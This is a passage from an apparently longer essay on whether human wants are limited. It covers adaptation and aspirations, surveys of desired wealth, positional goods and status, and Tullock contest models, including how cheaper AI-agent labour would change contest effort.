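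With adaptation, the pleasure of a new thing, such as a car, fades as people get used to it. With rising aspirations, people come to think they need more. Either process can bring satisfaction back towards where it started, but only rising aspirations produce a new want.

A small model shows how much difference it makes whether the standard follows income all the way. Let satisfaction be ln(y/a), where y is income and a is the income that people think they need, and let a settle in the long run at k × y^θ, where k is a constant and θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1. Then long-run satisfaction is

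(1 − θ) ln y − ln k

At first, a 50% rise in income adds ln 1.5 = 0.41 to satisfaction, because the family's standard has not yet moved. A share 1 − θ of that gain lasts. If θ is 0, the whole gain lasts. If θ is a half, the standard settles at about $73,500 and half the gain lasts. If θ is 1, the standard rises to $90,000 and none of the gain lasts.

When researchers compare people who have been on their incomes for years, they measure mostly the lasting effect of income on happiness. Kahneman and Deaton point out that when two people's incomes differ by $100,000, the difference in their well-being is far smaller than the joy and misery they would feel if they suddenly traded places. But someone deciding whether to go for a promotion judges it by the standard she has today, so she may see the full 0.41. With θ close to 1, she would find every further rise just as attractive, however rich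 she became, and never end up any happier. A plateau in happiness would therefore not have shown that the rich stop wanting money.

θ is probably below 1. If standards followed income completely, people who had long been rich would be no happier than people who had long been poor, and most surveys find that they are, although some of that may be happiness leading to income. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) comes at the question from another direction, with data that track 33 European countries over time. As a country's GDP per head changed, its people's everyday feelings tended to change in the same direction, which is hard to square with the view that feelings adapt quickly and completely. The paper does not claim to have shown cause.

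Other evidence suggests that standards vary widely with circumstances. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* covers 2,966 people in 19 small communities, most with money incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Life satisfaction averaged 6.8 out of 10, and in four communities it averaged above 8, higher than in many rich countries. Money income leaves out whatever people grow, catch or build for themselves, so these communities are less poor than their incomes imply. But their members don't seem to judge their lives by what an American household owns.

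### Whether new wants always replace old ones

The economist Richard Easterlin tried to observe rising aspirations directly, using a large American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. People looked at a list of ten desirable things, including a second car, a holiday home, nice clothes and travel, and marked the ones they had and the ones they wanted. Easterlin reported that as incomes rose, people had more of the ten but also wanted more of them. On average, they still wanted about two more than they had. He concluded that what people have and what they want grow by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't close.

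The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno dispute this. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (2024), they reanalysed the same survey with all 11,865 respondents over 16 years. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. In a blog post, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain complains that Easterlin's analyses used odd subsets of the data, such as one age group in one year, and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income even though respondents had reported their actual incomes.

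If Bain's description is accurate, these are serious faults, and the constant gap of two goods deserves much less confidence than economists have given it. But the faults don't show that people run out of wants. A list of ten goods, like a yes-or-no question about happiness, gives the people who are best off no way to report any more. A couple with the second car and the holiday home may now want several things that the survey never mentioned. Journal reviewers made this objection. Bain replies that nobody minded the short list when Easterlin used it, which is a fair complaint about the reviewers but doesn't answer their objection.

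The survey also asked more broadly whether people wanted a lot of money, and whether they wanted a job that paid much more than average. Only about half wanted either. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, which Bain connects with cuts in public services, though many other things changed in those years. So the desire for wealth varies between people and over time. But these results come from comparing richer people with poorer ones, and a person who gets richer may not become like those who were already rich.

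Part of the dispute is about what economists believe. Textbooks say that wants are unlimited, but a journal editor who rejected the reanalysis, himself an economist, told Bain that very few economists take this literally. Most economic models require only the weaker assumption that people would like more of something within the range of incomes studied.

### How much money people say they want

The most direct evidence on wants comes from a survey of 7,860 people on six continents, reported in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022). According to Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, people first imagined their absolutely ideal life and how much money they would want in it. They then chose which of eight imaginary lotteries to enter, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would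 have made the winner the richest person in the world.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Few chose the smallest sums, many chose between $1 million and $10 million, and the number of people then declined until hardly anyone chose $1 billion. But it rose again at $100 billion. Bain and Bongiorno think this last group wants as much money as it can get. The group made up between 8% and 39% of respondents, depending on the country, and less than a quarter overall. In the first round, 32% of Americans and 8% of Chinese respondents chose $100 billion. In the second round, Indonesia had the highest share.

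The second peak in these answers suggests that a separate minority has no particular sum in mind. If everyone had much the same wants and differed only slightly in how quickly extra money lost its value to them, the numbers should have tailed off smoothly towards the top.

People in this minority tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that put the group before the individual and accept large differences in power, but China, which fits that description, had few of them, according to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* A country's level of economic development made no difference, and according to Reynolds, neither did a person's gender, education, social class or politics. People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems,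 but most of them said they would spend it on themselves.

Earlier research found a similar pattern for other aims. The University of Bath's *Study points to a moderate version of the perfect life* reports that most participants did not aspire to be the richest or smartest, have perfect health, or live for an extremely long time.

Most people everywhere named a limit or something close to one, which supports the optimistic argument if we count people, but not if we add up the money they asked for. One person who asks for $100 billion asks for as much as 10,000 people who ask for $10 million each. At the lowest share of unlimited wants in the study, eight people in a group of 100 would choose $100 billion. Even if the other 92 all chose $10 million, those eight would account for 99.9% of the money requested. People don't simply receive what they ask for, so this doesn't predict who will end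 up with what, but it shows that we can learn little about the total from what most people want.

### Whether the stated limits would hold

The majority's answers also deserve some suspicion. The lotteries were imaginary, and winning one takes no effort. If people assumed the odds were the same, anyone who valued an extra dollar even slightly should have chosen the top prize. Ordinary diminishing returns can't explain why so many did not. They may really have wanted no more than $10 million. They may also have thought that $100 billion would bring begging letters, kidnappers and quarrels with their children, or have felt that a decent person doesn't ask for that much. If the trouble of owning a fortune put them off, the limit might be higher for someone with a good staff to handle it.

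Ten million dollars is also a lot of money. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* reports the study's calculation that $1 million comes to $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78. On the same basis, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year before any return on investments. The median household income in Killingsworth's smartphone study was $85,000, and more than nine in ten households had less than $200,000. Most people who say $10 million would be enough have never had close to that much, so they are guessing how they would feel. If standards rise with income, they will tend to underestimate how much they would want.

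A better test is to ask people who are already rich, and Donnelly and colleagues did something close to this. In their second survey, they asked everyone who rated their happiness below 10 how much more wealth they would need to move up one point. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was that no increase would change their happiness. Another 22.3% said they would need double their wealth, and 18.4% said they would need 50% more. People who had named an increase and rated their happiness below 9 were also asked what they would need to reach 10. Their most common answer was ten times their present wealth.

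Answers followed the same pattern at every level of wealth. People with more than $10 million were no more likely than people with $1 million to say that extra money would do nothing for them, and those who named an increase chose a similar multiple of a much larger sum. On these figures, a millionaire who expects to gain a point by doubling his money will probably expect the same from doubling it again once he has $2 million. That expectation also looks mistaken, since people with $2 million to $4.9 million were no happier than those with $1 million to $1.9 million.

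This counts against the idea that wants stop at around $10 million, but it doesn't refute it. People can think more money would make them happier without intending to get it. The 36.8% are also hard to interpret, as Donnelly and colleagues admit, because they may have been content with what they had or may have thought that no realistic sum would help. And people with more than $10 million may have been unusually ambitious before they got rich, in which case their answers would reflect the kind of people who get rich rather than the effect of wealth.

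*Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) examined how economic inequality affects the desire for wealth and status. In two experiments, with 321 and 596 people, higher inequality strengthened the desire. Data on 141,477 people in 73 countries and regions showed the same pattern, and the effect did not depend on how rich the society was. Growth that leaves inequality unchanged would therefore not be expected to weaken the desire. The same three psychologists reported in 2020 that people of higher social class desire wealth and status more than people of lower class do, and that experimentally raising people's class strengthens the desire. If that holds outside the laboratory, getting richer makes people want more, and the ambitions of the rich are partly a result of their position.

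These findings don't necessarily contradict the 33-country survey, in which class made no difference to who wanted unlimited money, because the two teams measured different things. Bain and Bongiorno asked how much money an ideal life requires, while Wang and colleagues measured how strongly people desire wealth and status. A lawyer and a cleaner might both choose the $10 million lottery, even if the lawyer wants the money much more. The experiments don't show that anyone's wants are unlimited. The lottery question also doesn't measure how hard people would work to get what they want.

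Wang and colleagues also found that inequality affects the classes for different reasons. Lower-class people wanted more wealth mainly to improve their lives, while higher-class people wanted it mainly because of how they compared with others. Someone who wants a better life might well stop at a particular sum, once life is good enough. Someone who wants to compare well with others would be satisfied with $10 million only as long as those people had less.

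## Goods valued for relative position

The American economist Thorstein Veblen wrote about the wish to compare well with others in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that people buy many things mainly to show that they can afford them, and called this conspicuous consumption. It happens in poor societies as well as rich ones. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) cites fieldwork among the Tsimane', hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, which found that men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on things like watches and radios. Such spending can also raise a person's status. In an experiment the paper describes, people looked at photographs and rated someone in a luxury-brand shirt as more respected and employable than someone in a nearly identical shirt without the brand.

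The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that growth can keep increasing the supply of ordinary goods but not of positional ones, so competition for positional goods becomes more important as a society gets richer. Writers who use the term often fail to distinguish between scarce places, signs of rank, and rank itself, which limit demand in different ways.

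A house on the seafront is scarce by nature, but its owner would enjoy the view just as much if nobody else wanted it. Hirsch counted such things as positional goods. The stricter definition excludes the view, because it covers only goods whose value to their owner depends on how they compare with what others have. Relative wealth still determines who gets the house. If 10,000 equally keen families want one of 100 houses, the richest 100 will get them, and doubling everyone's income will change only the price. So a family that cares only about living by the sea has a reason to want to be richer than its neighbours, even though one house will satisfy it.

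A luxury watch is a sign of rank. The manufacturer could easily make a million more, but then the watch would no longer set its owner apart, and he would need some other sign.

People can have rank without wealth. Anderson and colleagues mention a university research group in which members' standing had nothing to do with income and depended mainly on technical skill. Such a group has only one first place, and producing more goods cannot add another.

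### Putting other people into the utility function

To describe these wants, economists add a second quantity to the utility function. Let c be a person's own consumption, let c̄ be the average consumption of the people she compares herself with, and let r = c/c̄ be her relative consumption. Her utility is then u(c, r). An extra dollar raises both c and r, and the degree of positionality, γ (gamma), is the share of its value that comes through r:

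γ = (u_r/c̄) / (u_c + u_r/c̄)

Here u_c is the marginal utility of consumption with relative position held fixed, and u_r is the marginal utility of relative position with consumption held fixed. A person who ignores other people's consumption has a γ of 0, and one who values her own consumption only for the relative position it gives her has a γ of 1.

A simple model of utility that depends on relative position is u = ln c − γ ln c̄, where c is a person's consumption, c̄ is average consumption and γ is the weight she puts on that average. If only her consumption doubles, she gains 0.69. If everyone's doubles, she gains 0.69 × (1 − γ), which is 0.35 when γ is a half and nothing when γ is 1. The European data on growth and everyday feelings suggest that γ is below 1, since people tended to feel better as their country got richer.

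γ is constant in that version, but it can also rise as people get richer. Suppose that a person's utility is u = −1/c + a ln(c/c̄), where the first term is the value of her own consumption, with an η of 2, and the second comes from comparison with others. A 1% rise in her consumption is then worth about 1/c + a, in hundredths of a unit. As everyone's consumption grows, 1/c shrinks and a stays the same. If c starts at 1 and a is 0.25, γ is 0.2 at first, 0.5 when everyone's consumption is 4 times its starting level, and 0.96 when it is 100 times that level. The value of a 1% rise falls by about four-fifths over the whole period, but never below a. Hirsch's prediction can therefore follow from ordinary diminishing returns, provided that η for a person's own consumption is above 1 and her concern with relative position doesn't fade.

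### Asking people to choose between worlds

The standard way to measure γ is to ask people which of two imaginary worlds they would rather live in. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway did this in a 1998 survey of staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In the first world, respondents had more money than other people. In the second, they had more money than in the first but less than other people. Prices were the same in both. About half the respondents preferred the first world. The survey also asked about goods other than money. According to Anderson and colleagues, people cared most about relative position for attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least for holiday time.

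A later survey, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, offered a choice between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Only 33% chose the first option. When all the amounts were multiplied by four, 48% did. The second option doubles a respondent's own income but multiplies other people's by eight, so under the simple formula only someone with a γ above one third should prefer the first. This increase is what we would expect if comparison matters more as people get richer, but most of the respondents were presumably only imagining an income of $200,000.

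Other surveys have found similar differences between goods. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2007 Swedish survey in which income and cars were highly positional but leisure and car safety were not. In a 2005 survey it also quotes, people cared a good deal about relative position even for holidays and insurance, but more for houses and cars. Other people can see a car more easily than its safety rating, so people may care about relative position mostly for goods that others can compare.

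Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*. They gave 4,934 Americans up to five choices each between situations that differed in their own income, the country's average income, and what others believed their income to be. People would give up 0.164% of their income to lower everyone else's average income by 1%, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.16 in the simple formula. They would give up 0.259% to make others think they were 1% richer.

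These two figures suggest that people care much more about looking rich than about knowing privately that they are rich. If other people earn 1% less, a person becomes relatively richer both in fact and in appearance, yet people would pay less for this than for the appearance alone. Bottan and colleagues' best estimate is that only appearance matters, and they calculate that private satisfaction is at most 19.3% as important. People differ widely from these averages, and some would give up income to make others richer, perhaps because richer neighbours pay for better public services.

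The results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When people stated their own preferences, they preferred on average to look poorer than they were. The figures above come from a version that asked people to guess which option most others would choose, and paid them for guessing correctly. Bottan and colleagues assume that people base these guesses on their own preferences, and are more honest when they don't have to admit them. But earlier research cited in the paper found that people think others care more about status than they do themselves. If that belief is wrong, the paid guesses will exaggerate how much people care about status.

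*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues more broadly that answers to these surveys depend on the survey's design and on how much respondents know, while people's actual choices show that they care about real income. The first claim is clearly right, given the reversal that Bottan and colleagues found. Shigeoka and Yamada (2016), in *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK*, also found a difference between countries, with British respondents comparing incomes more than Americans did. So γ for income is probably above zero for most people in rich countries, but no particular value deserves much weight.

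### Neighbours, colleagues and excluded buyers

Evidence from real life avoids some of these problems. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) used interviews from between 1987 and 1994 in which 8,944 Americans rated their happiness from 1 to 7. People with a given income were less happy if their neighbours earned more. The areas he compared had roughly 100,000 people each, so most of these "neighbours" had never met. Luttmer concluded that the most likely explanation was that people's utility depends on relative as well as absolute consumption.

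The link between well-being and other people's wealth depends on the size of the area. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used American data on postcodes and metropolitan areas, and found that having rich people close by was associated with higher well-being, while having rich people across the region was associated with lower well-being. Neighbours pay for parks and schools, drive up prices, and give others an idea of what they might earn themselves. This last effect may be one reason why results are more mixed in developing countries, where people may take a neighbour's success as a sign that they will earn more too.

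Luttmer measured people's earnings against the average, but people may care about rank instead. If five colleagues earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and the highest earner's pay doubles, the average rises from $40,000 to $52,000. The colleague on $50,000 goes from above average to below it but is still second. Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore argued for rank in a 2010 paper subtitled "Rank of income, not income, affects life satisfaction". Anderson and colleagues report that the paper compared people in England with others in areas of about 5,000 people. The "not income" is a strong claim, because people whose incomes rise relative to their neighbours' tend to rise in rank too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

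In 2012, David Card and three other economists reported an experiment in which they told some University of California employees, chosen at random, about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the typical colleague in a similar job became less satisfied, and more of them planned to look for another job. Those who earned more did not become more satisfied. If this result is typical, people care more about not falling behind than about getting ahead.

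People also consider how they compare with others when they decide where to live. Bottan and Perez-Truglia studied 1,080 final-year medical students choosing where to train. Each student's choice of city affected how their income would compare with other people's. The results suggest that the students cared about this, though single students and those with partners had different preferences. This is evidence that relative income affects real decisions as well as survey answers.

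Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people value a good more because others can't have it. Participants would pay more for a good as more people were explicitly barred from buying it. When the researchers barred some people from an auction at random, the remaining bidders bid substantially more, though economists would normally expect bidders with fewer rivals to bid the same or less. The effect was large enough that a seller could expect to gain more by excluding people than by adding bidders. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* describes two of the experiments, which had almost 400 participants in all. Because the exclusions were random, owning the good showed nothing about the buyer's wealth or taste, so people seem to enjoy having what others can't have even when it doesn't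 signal anything about them.

### Whether everyone wants status

Most of these experiments are about money, but money may be a means to status, meaning respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others. Anderson and colleagues set four tests for whether the desire for status is a fundamental human motive, and reviewed the evidence.

The first is whether status affects people's long-term well-being and health. Across studies of friends, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people's standing in their own group predicted their well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. That is far stronger than the correlation of 0.09 between log income and happiness in the smartphone data, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Graduates of a business school became happier if their status at work was higher than it had been among their classmates, and less happy if it was lower.

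The second test is whether the desire for status drives a wide range of behaviour. People quickly notice who has status, work harder and give more when others are watching, and get angry at public insults. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title.

The third question is whether people want status for its own sake or only as a way to be liked. Status was still linked to well-being in every study that adjusted for how accepted people felt. People will also risk being liked less to protect their status, for instance by refusing to ask for help.

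The fourth test is whether the motive is universal. A study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that people who felt respected were happier everywhere, but Anderson and colleagues admit that research comparing cultures is otherwise scarce.

They concluded that the desire for status passes all four tests. However, the tests don't measure whether the desire can be satisfied. Hunger would also pass all four, even though a meal satisfies it for several hours.

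Some evidence suggests that gaining status strengthens the desire for it. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants cared more than others about whether the person they were negotiating with showed them respect. In another, people who had just learned that their group thought highly of them gave more to the group in the next round, while people who had learned that they were middling gave less. People with high status also show a stronger stress response when they might look incompetent. But other experiments found that people will pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it, so those at the top may just be afraid of losing what they have, which would make them keep working without wanting to rise further.

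Another possibility is that people want respect but don't mind if others have as much. *Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) tested this with 226 students in groups of five. Each student rated the others from descriptions and then received a false report of the group's ratings. The report gave the student's own status as either 4 or 6 out of 7, and the others' average as either 4 or 6. Students felt better when the others had low ratings. Students with a 6 felt better if the others had 4s than if they had 6s, although this result was borderline (p = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone had a 4.

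Anderson and Hildreth infer that only relative status mattered. But they had told the students that the ratings would determine who led the group in a later exercise. Only one person could lead, so a rating of 6 didn't help a student if everyone else also had a 6. The experiment may show how people feel about winning a single prize more than how they feel about respect.

In the second study, 715 Americans chose between two groups. In group A, the participant's status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In group B, the others' status would average 4, and the participant's own status varied between versions of the question. Each participant saw one version.

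| Own status in group B | γ at which A and B are equally good | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

From these shares they estimated an average γ of 0.52, which means that relative and absolute status matter about equally. The study supports the claim that many people want more status than others have, but the answers at both ends of the table suggest that 0.52 is a rough figure. In the top row, people could choose group B without giving up any status of their own, but a quarter preferred the group in which others had more status than they did. In the bottom row, a person in group B has less status than in group A and is behind the others by the same proportion. No γ between 0 and 1 gives anyone a reason to prefer group B, but 27% did. They may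 have looked at the gap in points, which is smaller in group B, or chosen carelessly.

### Wanting a rank and wanting a lead

People's wants can conflict even if each want has a limit. Demand for relative position therefore need not be endless just because position is zero-sum, contrary to the pessimistic argument.

Suppose five people all want to chair the same committee, and would ask for nothing more if they got the post. Although each want is limited, only one person can have the post, and making all five a thousand times richer would not change that. Now suppose five mathematicians each want to prove as many theorems as possible. Their wants have no limit but don't conflict, and one person's theorem may well help the others.

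Relative wants take several forms, and not all are zero-sum. The table shows what happens when five people all have the same want.

| What each of the five wants | Whether a person can finish | How many can have it at once |
|---|---|---|
| At least the average income | Yes | Five, if their incomes are equal |
| More than the average income | Yes | Four |
| The respect of two of the others | Yes | Five |
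| The highest income | Yes | One |
| The widest possible lead in income | No | None |

Someone who wants only to be first can succeed, since a ranking has a top. He then has to defend his place, which may take effort for as long as he has rivals, but he has no reason to want a bigger lead than he needs to be safe. The effort required depends on what his rivals do.

Someone who wants the widest possible lead has no stopping point. Diminishing returns may slow him, but he will want more whenever the cost falls, as with the lawyer's summaries. A rival who wants only first place would use the same fall in cost to stay there with less work.

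It is hard to tell from the experiments which of these two men is more common. In most of them, people answer questions about income relative to an average, and both men would accept a loss to get further above it. In the 33-country survey, someone who chose $100 billion might have wanted to be the richest person in the world or just to have as much as possible. A better test would be to find people who are already first and offer to sell them a wider lead. The exclusion experiments come closer, because people paid more for each additional group that missed out. But even the wish to exclude others reaches its limit when nobody else can have the thing.

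There is better evidence that many people don't need to be first. Anderson and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 88% of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank in their group. When the same researchers asked about real groups, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Those who chose a lower rank in the laboratory may have thought the group expected it, so the 55% may understate how many people would like to be on top. But if people follow such expectations in ordinary life, their demand for high rank is still limited. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that people who have almost no chance of high status may protect themselves by wanting it less.

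People can also avoid a contest by joining another group. One group of 100 people has one first place, but the same people split into groups of five have 20. In experiments that Anderson and colleagues describe, people overwhelmingly preferred high standing in a middling organisation to middling standing in a prestigious one. A chess player who wants the respect of the 30 people at her club might only need to learn a few good openings and be patient with beginners.

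Pursuing respect too hard may even be counterproductive. *Be careful what you wish for* reports that groups give less status to people they see as wanting it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that psychological health tended to be better among people who thought they had high status and worse among those who aspired to more. Their data can't show which came first, but they suggest that having status is different from wanting more of it.

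Small groups limit demand only while people stay in them. The richest woman in a village may be content until she moves to the capital, where a thousand people are richer. If she gets ahead of them too, she may start to compare herself with billionaires abroad. At each stage she wants only to be first, which is a goal with a limit. The sequence ends at the richest person in the world, but almost everyone stops before then because they give up, run out of time, or find a group they like.

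## How status competition raises effort without changing ranks

A person who wants only to be first needs to do just enough to stay ahead, but how much is enough depends on her rivals. Suppose two architects want to design their city's new opera house. Neither wants to design a second one, so each desire has a clear limit. They compete by producing design studies, and the more studies an architect submits, the better her chances with the jury. The loser gets nothing back for her work. Economists call this a contest, and their standard model of it comes from a 1980 paper by Gordon Tullock.

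### The Tullock contest

In the model, n rivals compete for one prize, which is worth V to each of them. A rival who supplies x units of effort pays c for each unit, and her chance of winning equals her share of everyone's total effort, X. Her expected gain is therefore

V × (x/X) − c × x

One more unit of effort raises her chance of winning by about (X − x)/X². She keeps adding effort until that increase, multiplied by V, is worth only what the unit costs:

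V(X − x)/X² = c

Equal rivals all supply the same amount, so X = nx. Putting this into the equation and solving for x gives

x = V(n − 1)/(n²c)

Together the rivals spend n × c × x, which equals V(n − 1)/n. The unit cost of effort, c, cancels out, so it doesn't affect total spending.

Suppose the opera house commission is worth 100 to each of two architects. If a study costs 1 to produce, each architect produces 25, and together they spend 50. If AI agents then cut the cost of a study to 0.1, each architect produces 250. The jury receives 500 studies instead of 50, but total spending is still 50 and each architect still has an even chance of winning. Each can expect to gain 25 both before and after the change (half of 100, minus the 25 she spends). If the jury tossed a coin instead, neither would spend anything on studies, and each could expect to gain 50.

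The architects' demand for studies rises tenfold when the cost c falls tenfold, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero. An individual buying things for herself responds this way when her η is 1, which means her utility has no ceiling. The architects want only one commission each, and they produce the same pattern only because they compete with each other.

This contest ends when the jury decides. But many positions, such as being the largest firm in a market or the most admired host in a social circle, have to be defended, so the rivals repeat the effort every year.

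More rivals waste more of the prize. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, that total spending approaches the full value of the prize, V, as the number of rivals, n, grows. Ten rivals for the opera house would spend 90 between them, and a hundred would spend 99. Each rival expects to gain V/n², so people keep entering until that falls to what they could earn elsewhere. Two architects compete if each could earn 25 elsewhere, and ten compete if each could earn only 1. AI agents might draw more people in, because someone whose agents can prepare an entry over a weekend gives up less than someone who has to spend a year on it.

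In a 2013 review of laboratory contests, Roman Sheremeta found that participants typically spend much more than the formula predicts, perhaps because they enjoy winning for its own sake.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The cancelling of c depends on several assumptions, including equal rivals and a fixed prize. The formula also assumes that extra effort always counts, so that 250 studies against 250 is the same as 25 against 25. A real jury would probably stop reading long before the five-hundredth study. If studies beyond the fortieth had no effect on the jury, neither architect would produce more than 40, however little each one cost. Corchón's general model rules this out by assuming that the impact of effort can grow without limit.

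Luck and taste can also weaken the link between effort and winning. Corchón models this by raising each rival's effort to a power, ε (epsilon), before calculating the shares. Setting ε = 1 gives Tullock's basic model, and at ε = 0 effort makes no difference. At ε = 0.5 the two architects spend 25 between them instead of 50. If studies became ten times cheaper, the jury would still receive ten times as many.

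The prize may also grow with the rivals' work, as it might in a race to develop a drug, where everyone's research adds to what the winner can use. If each unit of effort adds 0.05 to the prize, the effect on the rivals is the same as cutting the cost of each unit by 0.05. At a cost of 1, each of two rivals then supplies 26 units instead of 25. At a cost of 0.1, each supplies 500 instead of 250. If the cost fell to 0.05 or below, neither rival would have any reason to stop adding effort, and Corchón needs a further assumption to exclude this case. Some of the effort in such a contest would be useful to other people, so a government might want to encourage it.

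Inequality between rivals changes the result most. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives formulas for the effort of rivals with different costs. The table applies these formulas to the two architects, A and B, when A gets cheap AI agents before B does.

| Cost of a study | Studies by A and B | Total spending | A's chance of winning | Expected gain of A and B |
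|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 25 and 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 and 25 |
| 0.1 for A, 1 for B | 83 and 8 | 16.5 | 91% | 83 and 0.8 |
| 0.1 for both | 250 and 250 | 50 | 50% | 25 and 25 |

When only A has the agents, B nearly gives up, and total spending falls by two-thirds. A has no reason to produce many more than 83 studies, and however cheap hers became, she would never produce more than 100 as long as B's still cost 1. So a rival who is far ahead levels off, and the number of studies rises sharply only when B gets the agents too. Both have a strong reason to get them, because A's expected gain more than triples when she gets them first, and B's then rises from almost nothing to 25 when B also gets them. Once both have the agents, they are back where they started, except that they produce ten times as much work.

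With three or more rivals, the weakest may not compete at all. Díaz-García and colleagues' formulas imply that when three rivals value the prize equally, the one with the highest cost stays out if her cost is at least the sum of the other two costs. A third architect without agents would therefore not enter against A and B. But according to *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), at least two rivals always stay active. If the leaders are close to each other, a large gap between them and everyone else doesn't reduce their effort.

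### Status games in a growing economy

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) applies similar reasoning to a whole society. In its model, people care about how their consumption of one good, used for display, ranks against other people's. Each person chooses how much to spend on it, expecting others to do the same, and everyone spends more than is efficient. Because people with higher incomes also spend more on display, the final ranking is the same as the ranking by income, and the extra spending moves nobody up.

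In their model, growth leads almost everyone to spend more on display. People at any given income are also worse off than people with the same income in a poorer society. A household on $50,000, for example, ranks lower when its neighbours have more. But growth also raises incomes, so this result doesn't mean that growth leaves people worse off overall.

In the model, greater equality can also hurt the poor. If three people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, an extra $1,000 spent on display is unlikely to change anyone's rank. If they have $40,000, $40,500 and $41,000, the same $1,000 could move the poorest person to the top, so all three have more reason to compete. This result depends on people caring only about rank. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins considers people who also care about the size of the gaps, and finds that more inequality can raise consumption at most income levels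 and lower welfare at all of them. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a more equal society would compete less.

In a 2014 paper, Robert Frank, Adam Seth Levine and Oege Dijk described how competition might spread through "expenditure cascades". When the richest people build bigger houses, the people just below them come to see their own as small and build bigger ones too. The next group follows, and so on down the income scale. This can happen even if few people compare themselves with the very richest. *Keeping Up with "The Joneses"*, a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that if even a few people start comparing themselves with others more strongly, everyone consumes more and is worse off.

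Frank and his co-authors looked for signs of cascades in American states and in the 100 most populous counties. Bankruptcies, divorces and commuting times had tended to rise most where income inequality had grown fastest, as we might expect if families were straining to afford houses in good areas. But these are indirect signs of overspending, and places where inequality grows quickly differ in many other ways, such as their industries and house prices.

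Other evidence goes against cascades. Olivier Coibion and three other economists reported in 2014 that low-income households in more unequal parts of the United States had taken on less debt, relative to their incomes, than similar households in more equal parts. If poorer families were borrowing to keep up with the rich, those in unequal areas should have taken on more. Coibion and his co-authors attribute the pattern to banks, which may lend less readily to poorer applicants in unequal areas, so some families may have wanted to keep up but been unable to borrow. American data on visible purchases also fit the theory poorly. Households on a given income spend less on such goods when other people of the same race in their state are richer. One explanation is that people in poorer groups have more to gain by showing that they aren't poor. Cascades probably happen in particular markets, such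 as housing near good schools, but the evidence that they drive consumption as a whole is weak.

### When goods cost almost nothing

The architects made more studies once they became easier to produce, because the jury kept counting them. Displays of status don't always multiply when they become easier, because a sign of rank is useless once everyone has it.

In a thought experiment from the debate about automation, somebody invents a machine that can produce any good, and most services, at no cost. While only some people have one, the goods it makes become cheap, and services that still need people become expensive by comparison. Once everyone has a machine, prices fall to zero. Other people can then learn nothing about someone from their famous-brand trainers, which used to cost €870.

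Time would still be scarce, because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. People who want to show their rank would therefore look for things that take up other people's time, such as a hand-sewn coat or a meal that a cook prepares in person. They would have to offer something in return, mainly their own time, since goods would be free. So people would still work for each other and use money to keep track of it. Some people's time would be worth much more than others', so there would still be rich and poor.

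The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Hand-made furniture often costs more than machine-made furniture that does the same job, and some shirtmakers embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt to make it look less machine-made. The argument would fail if the machine could copy people, since human time would then be as plentiful as the goods it makes.

Sellers can also keep goods scarce. *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Hodrick and Bernheim, 1996) shows how a luxury brand that is no better than a budget brand can sell at a higher price to people who want to advertise their wealth, because the high price is what advertises it. A company with a trademark and a reliable register of owners might keep selling expensive trainers after the machine had made identical ones free, if people cared which pair was genuine. Status competition then wouldn't have to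 move to human time.

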